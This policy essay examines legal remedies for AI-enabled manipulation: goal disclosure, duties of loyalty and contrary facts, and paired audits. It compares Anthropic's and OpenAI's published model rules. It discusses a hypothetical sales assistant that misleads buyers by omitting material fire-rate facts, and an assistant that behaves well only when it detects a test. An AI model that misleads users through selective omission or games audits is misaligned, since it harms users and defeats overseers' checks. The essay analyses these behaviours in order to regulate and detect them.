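A law against AI-enabled manipulation has to distinguish a car dealer's AI assistant, which advises buyers while serving the dealer, from a writing tool that serves the person using it. Someone who has the tool draft a leaflet against restrictions on petrol cars knows the leaflet is one-sided, and so do most of its readers. Requiring the tool to add the case for restrictions would control what the leaflet's author can use it to say.

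American investment law makes a similar distinction. Christopher Lowe lost his registration as an investment adviser after criminal convictions but kept publishing stock-market newsletters. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that he didn't need to be registered, because the newsletters gave every subscriber the same general advice and were not disguised promotion. An adviser's special duties apply in personal relationships, where the adviser responds to one client's needs.

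A chatbot that answers an individual buyer's questions is more like a personal adviser than a newsletter. A campaign group's chatbot is harder to classify. It also talks to people one at a time, but a voter who opens it on the group's website knows whom it serves, just as they would with a canvasser at the door. A law could reasonably treat it as advocacy as long as the chatbot names the group.

### Requiring a truth constraint

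A law could require companies to instruct their models to persuade only with accurate claims. The duty would apply whenever a system makes factual claims, and it would mainly stop invented evidence. It is worth having because Costello and colleagues found that a truth constraint removed more than half of GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracy theories. However, they describe their constraint as a proof of concept rather than a robust safeguard against determined misuse.

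The constraint would not change the dealer's answer, because the 12 fires really happened. It might even make buyers less careful, since a dealer could truthfully advertise an assistant that "uses only verified facts". Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox", in which more accurate systems encourage blind trust and so make other kinds of distortion more harmful.

The constraint would also burden some accurate speech. A company facing fines for false claims would probably train its models to avoid anything disputed, including claims that later turn out to be right. Lawmakers would need exceptions for fiction and satire.

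### Disclosing the system's goal

The law could also require operators to disclose any goal they give a system besides helping the user. The dealer, for example, would have to disclose that it had told its assistant to favour petrol cars. Akbulut and colleagues include transparent goals in their definition of rational persuasion, which they contrast with manipulation. This duty would burden accurate speech very little, because the assistant could still make all the same arguments.

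In 1963, the Supreme Court upheld a similar duty for investment advisers. Capital Gains Research Bureau sold a newsletter to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times, it bought shares, recommended them, and sold them at a profit when the price rose. The Court held that the regulator could make it disclose this practice without proving that the firm meant to harm anyone or that its recommendations were false.

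Disclosure doesn't always help the person who receives it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimate was too high suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, and their estimates became less accurate. A dealer might similarly give its AI system more aggressive instructions once a notice had warned buyers.

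An assistant that learned its slant from past sales might have no written goal to disclose, so the law would have to cover both what the operator trained the assistant to achieve and what the operator told it to do.

### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin's *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) proposes treating some online companies a little like doctors and lawyers. Clients depend on these professionals, know less than they do and cannot easily check their work, so the law makes the professionals fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests. A court can penalise a lawyer for advice that betrays a client, but could not punish the same words in a newspaper. Balkin argues that companies that collect personal data and invite trust have a similar relationship with their users, so governments can, without censoring public debate, stop them from using that data against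 users.

Later proposals extend the idea from data to the design of technology. Richards and Hartzog (2021) would prohibit companies from designing products that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. *AI Loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies the principle to AI assistants, which should avoid conflicts of interest or make them clear.

A duty of loyalty would begin when a system invites someone to rely on its advice. It is the broadest of the five options because it could cover framing that creates no false belief. An assistant that chose the wording "99.98 percent did not catch fire" to hide a threefold difference in risk would be working against the buyer, even if the buyer could do the arithmetic.

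Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, who may profit when users lose. They also doubt that a company can be loyal to users while its business depends on influencing them for advertisers. The shareholder objection is weaker, since directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money. The conflict with advertising is real, and a serious duty of loyalty would probably force some companies to change how they earn money.

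A duty of loyalty also fits the dealer poorly. A fully loyal assistant would send some buyers to a competitor, which people don't expect of a salesperson. The duty makes more sense for a general-purpose assistant or an AI agent that shops on someone's behalf. It could apply to the dealer in a limited form if the dealer's assistant presented itself as an independent adviser.

A badly written duty could lead to more omissions. For example, an assistant might hide the 12 fires from an anxious buyer for the buyer's own good. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's latest rules for its models, which warn that a model risks paternalism if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. Loyalty should therefore mean serving the interests that users express.

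### A duty to state contrary facts

The most direct remedy for the dealer's omission is a duty to state material contrary facts. If an assistant answers a question about a decision with a fact that favours one option, it would also have to state any fact that would probably change the user's conclusion. In the car example, the assistant would have to state both fire rates.

American rules on prescription-drug advertising already work somewhat like this. An advertisement that promotes a drug's benefits must present a "fair balance" of benefits and risks, and the rules also cover how prominently each appears. A duty for AI assistants should cover prominence too, because a model can slant an answer without leaving anything out.

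A duty to add facts still interferes with speech. In *Zauderer* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information because it was factual, uncontroversial and likely to prevent deception. But in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court rejected a California law that made clinics opposed to abortion post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. A duty to state fire rates in a sales conversation resembles the lawyer's case, while a duty to add the government's preferred facts to a political answer is much closer to the clinics' case.

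The duty would burden accurate speech mainly by adding clutter. A cautious company might add a dozen qualifications to every answer, and the user might miss the important one. Limiting the duty to the one or two facts most likely to change the user's mind would help.

### Paired audits

Regulators could check any of these duties by comparing an assistant's answers with and without its commercial goal. JANUS provides a model for such an audit, which could work as follows:

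1. The regulator obtains the assistant's real instructions and the facts it can draw on.
2. It makes a second version without the sales goal and changes nothing else.
3. It puts the same questions to both versions.
4. It compares how often, how early and how clearly each version states the important facts.

The goal prompts in *JANUS* specify what an institution wants but not how the model should achieve it. A model can therefore recommend the institution's product openly and still present the evidence fairly. An audit with the same design would not penalise the dealer's assistant just for selling cars.

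Large omissions would be cheap to detect. If the neutral version gave both fire rates in 95 percent of answers and the dealer's version did so in 10 percent, ten questions would probably be enough to reveal the difference. A drop from 95 to 90 percent is harder to find. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, the regulator would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 0.05² ≈ 431

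answers from each version. Software could collect those in an afternoon, but a regulator would still need a reliable way to score them.

Audits place almost no direct burden on speech, but companies could cheat. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. An AI assistant could likewise behave well only when its questions looked like a test, so a regulator should also sample real conversations, with users' personal details removed.

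A bad audit result is better used to start an investigation than to set a fine, because it would not prove that buyers were harmed. Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds.

### What developers already promise

Some developers' published rules already cover accurate statements that mislead. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements, deceptive framing, selective emphasis, misleading implicature" and similar methods. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec (October 2025 version), tells models not to mislead by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding", which it calls lying by omission.

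The two documents differ more on what a business that builds a product on the model may change:

| Question | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May the model mislead with true statements? | No | Not by default |
| Must it volunteer facts? | Weak duty, which business reasons can outweigh | It should be forthright, especially about anything surprising or consequential |
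| What can a business change? | It can promote its own products and withhold information, but cannot use deceptive tactics that could harm users | It can override the honesty rule with an explicit instruction, within OpenAI's usage policies |
| Can users ask for one-sided writing? | Yes | Generally yes |

Suppose the dealer instructs its assistant never to discuss petrol-car fires, and a buyer asks which type of car burns more often. Under Anthropic's rules, the model could decline to make the comparison, but it shouldn't mention only the 12 electric-car fires. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, an explicit instruction might permit that misleading answer, unless OpenAI treated the answer as deception that its usage policies prohibit.

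OpenAI's 2025 rules also prohibit "selective emphasis", but only when the model is pursuing an agenda of its own, so the prohibition doesn't cover a model serving the dealer's agenda. If a business tells the model to use only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. But if the business has explicitly marked an instruction as confidential, the model may follow it without telling the user, even if this misleads them. A legal duty to disclose goals would stop the dealer from keeping its goals confidential in this way.

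OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced in October 2026 that the Model Spec had been reorganised around five values, including honesty and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts and considers them similar in practice. The order of authority among OpenAI, businesses and users is essentially unchanged, so a business can probably still override much of the default behaviour.

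Anthropic and OpenAI both allow open advocacy. Anthropic's constitution treats a persuasive essay as a performance, because the user who requested it knows it doesn't express the model's own view. In an example from OpenAI's rules, the model should fulfil a request to argue for a three-storey limit on city buildings. The constitution also lets a model choose what to emphasise out of kindness. If someone's pet has died of a preventable illness, the model shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that things look clearer in hindsight. A law against selective emphasis would need to allow similar tact.

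These promises do not guarantee how a model will behave. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes, and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published rules, using each developer's models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent. Regulators can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but a company that publishes its rules as aims has a good defence.

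### Safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They disagree about whether to include persuasion. OpenAI included it in its first framework in 2023 but removed it from the list of tracked capabilities in April 2025, saying it would address the risk through its Model Spec and usage rules. Anthropic left persuasion out of its 2024 framework because it considered the capability too poorly understood. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025.

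Google DeepMind's threshold doesn't depend on false statements, but it concerns manipulation that could cause severe harm on a large scale. The car dealer's assistant would fall far below it. Akbulut and colleagues, whose earlier results appeared in the framework report for Gemini 3 Pro, point out that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society, which a threshold like this could miss.

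### Who decides which facts are material?

The duty to state contrary facts requires someone to decide which facts matter. A regulator could get this wrong, and companies might follow its mistakes to avoid a fine.

The problem is smaller when the decision is specific. Two of the JANUS researchers independently rated 40 scenarios on several criteria, including whether each fact could plausibly affect the recipient's decision. Their kappa averaged 0.87, far above the agreement on misleading statements in Jones and colleagues' study. The comparison favors the JANUS raters, because their version of kappa gives partial credit for near-agreement and they were rating facts written for the purpose. Still, judging whether a fact bears on a known person's decision is probably easier than judging whether a statement misleads in general.

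Another solution comes from drug advertising, where regulators approve a drug's label in advance, so a company knows the main risks before it writes an advertisement. A transport authority could similarly publish standard fire rates. This approach works for products that people compare on familiar measures, but it would not work for most political questions.

### State-defined neutrality

If a government can require AI systems to be balanced, it can also decide what counts as balanced. President Trump's July 2025 order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes suitable models as "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), but gives no example of a conservative dogma. A later government could keep the neutrality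 requirement and name a different dogma as the example.

The order is less restrictive than this suggests. It covers only what the government buys, and a government needs some criteria for choosing software. Developers may also build in ideological judgements if these are readily accessible to the user, and the order directs officials to let sellers comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions, which resembles goal disclosure. But a company that wants federal contracts may not want to maintain a separate model for everyone else, so the government's preferences could also shape the model that private users get.

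China goes much further. Its 2023 rules require generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". American courts would almost certainly reject a similar rule. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled how far this protection extends to the output of AI models.

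If lawmakers leave the matter to companies, someone at each company still has to define neutrality. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, an approach the company acknowledges may be controversial. The rules also treat factual questions differently from moral ones, a distinction lawmakers could borrow. A duty to state contrary facts could apply when someone asks which cars catch fire more often, but not when someone asks whether the government should restrict petrol cars.

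### Open-weight models

A duty on the maker of an open-weight model would achieve little, because anyone can download the model, run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards. A home computer that produces 50 tokens a second could write all of the campaign's 24,000 posts in about 13 hours, if each post is about 100 tokens long.

The objection is much weaker for duties on the business that uses the model. The dealer is easy to identify and find, and it can be held responsible for what its assistant tells buyers wherever the model came from. A law should therefore require the dealer to state contrary facts, and require the model's maker only to avoid making compliance impossible. A hidden campaign is more likely to escape enforcement, because a regulator first has to find out who runs it.

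### The two car-fire cases

The options do much more about the dealer's assistant than about the campaign:

| Option | Dealer's assistant | Campaign with 2,000 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth constraint | No effect on the accurate answer | No effect on the accurate posts |
| Goal disclosure | Buyers learn that it favours petrol cars | Readers learn of the campaign, if the operator complies |
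| Duty of loyalty | Applies only if it presents itself as an independent adviser | Does not apply, because readers are not the system's users |
| Contrary facts | Buyers who ask about fire risk get both rates | Does not apply, because the posts are not advice |
| Paired audit | Shows whether the sales goal removes the fire rates | Can test a model in advance, but not a hidden operator's version |

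For the dealer, the duty to state contrary facts is the best of the five because it gives the buyer the facts the buyer lacks and applies only after the buyer has asked. Adding goal disclosure would take little extra effort.

Loyalty to the user could make matters worse in the campaign's case, because the user is the campaign's operator and a loyal model would write the posts. The developer needs a separate rule to protect people outside the conversation. Anthropic's constitution deals with such requests under avoiding harm, because its honesty rules cover only the model's own sincere assertions. OpenAI's Model Spec has a red line against using its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, and Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in October 2026.

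A developer can apply such a rule without judging the posts about fires. It could help a voter write one angry post about the 12 fires, but refuse an operator who asks for 2,000 invented people to publish such a post. It would need to review each account's requests together, because an operator could ask for one invented person at a time.
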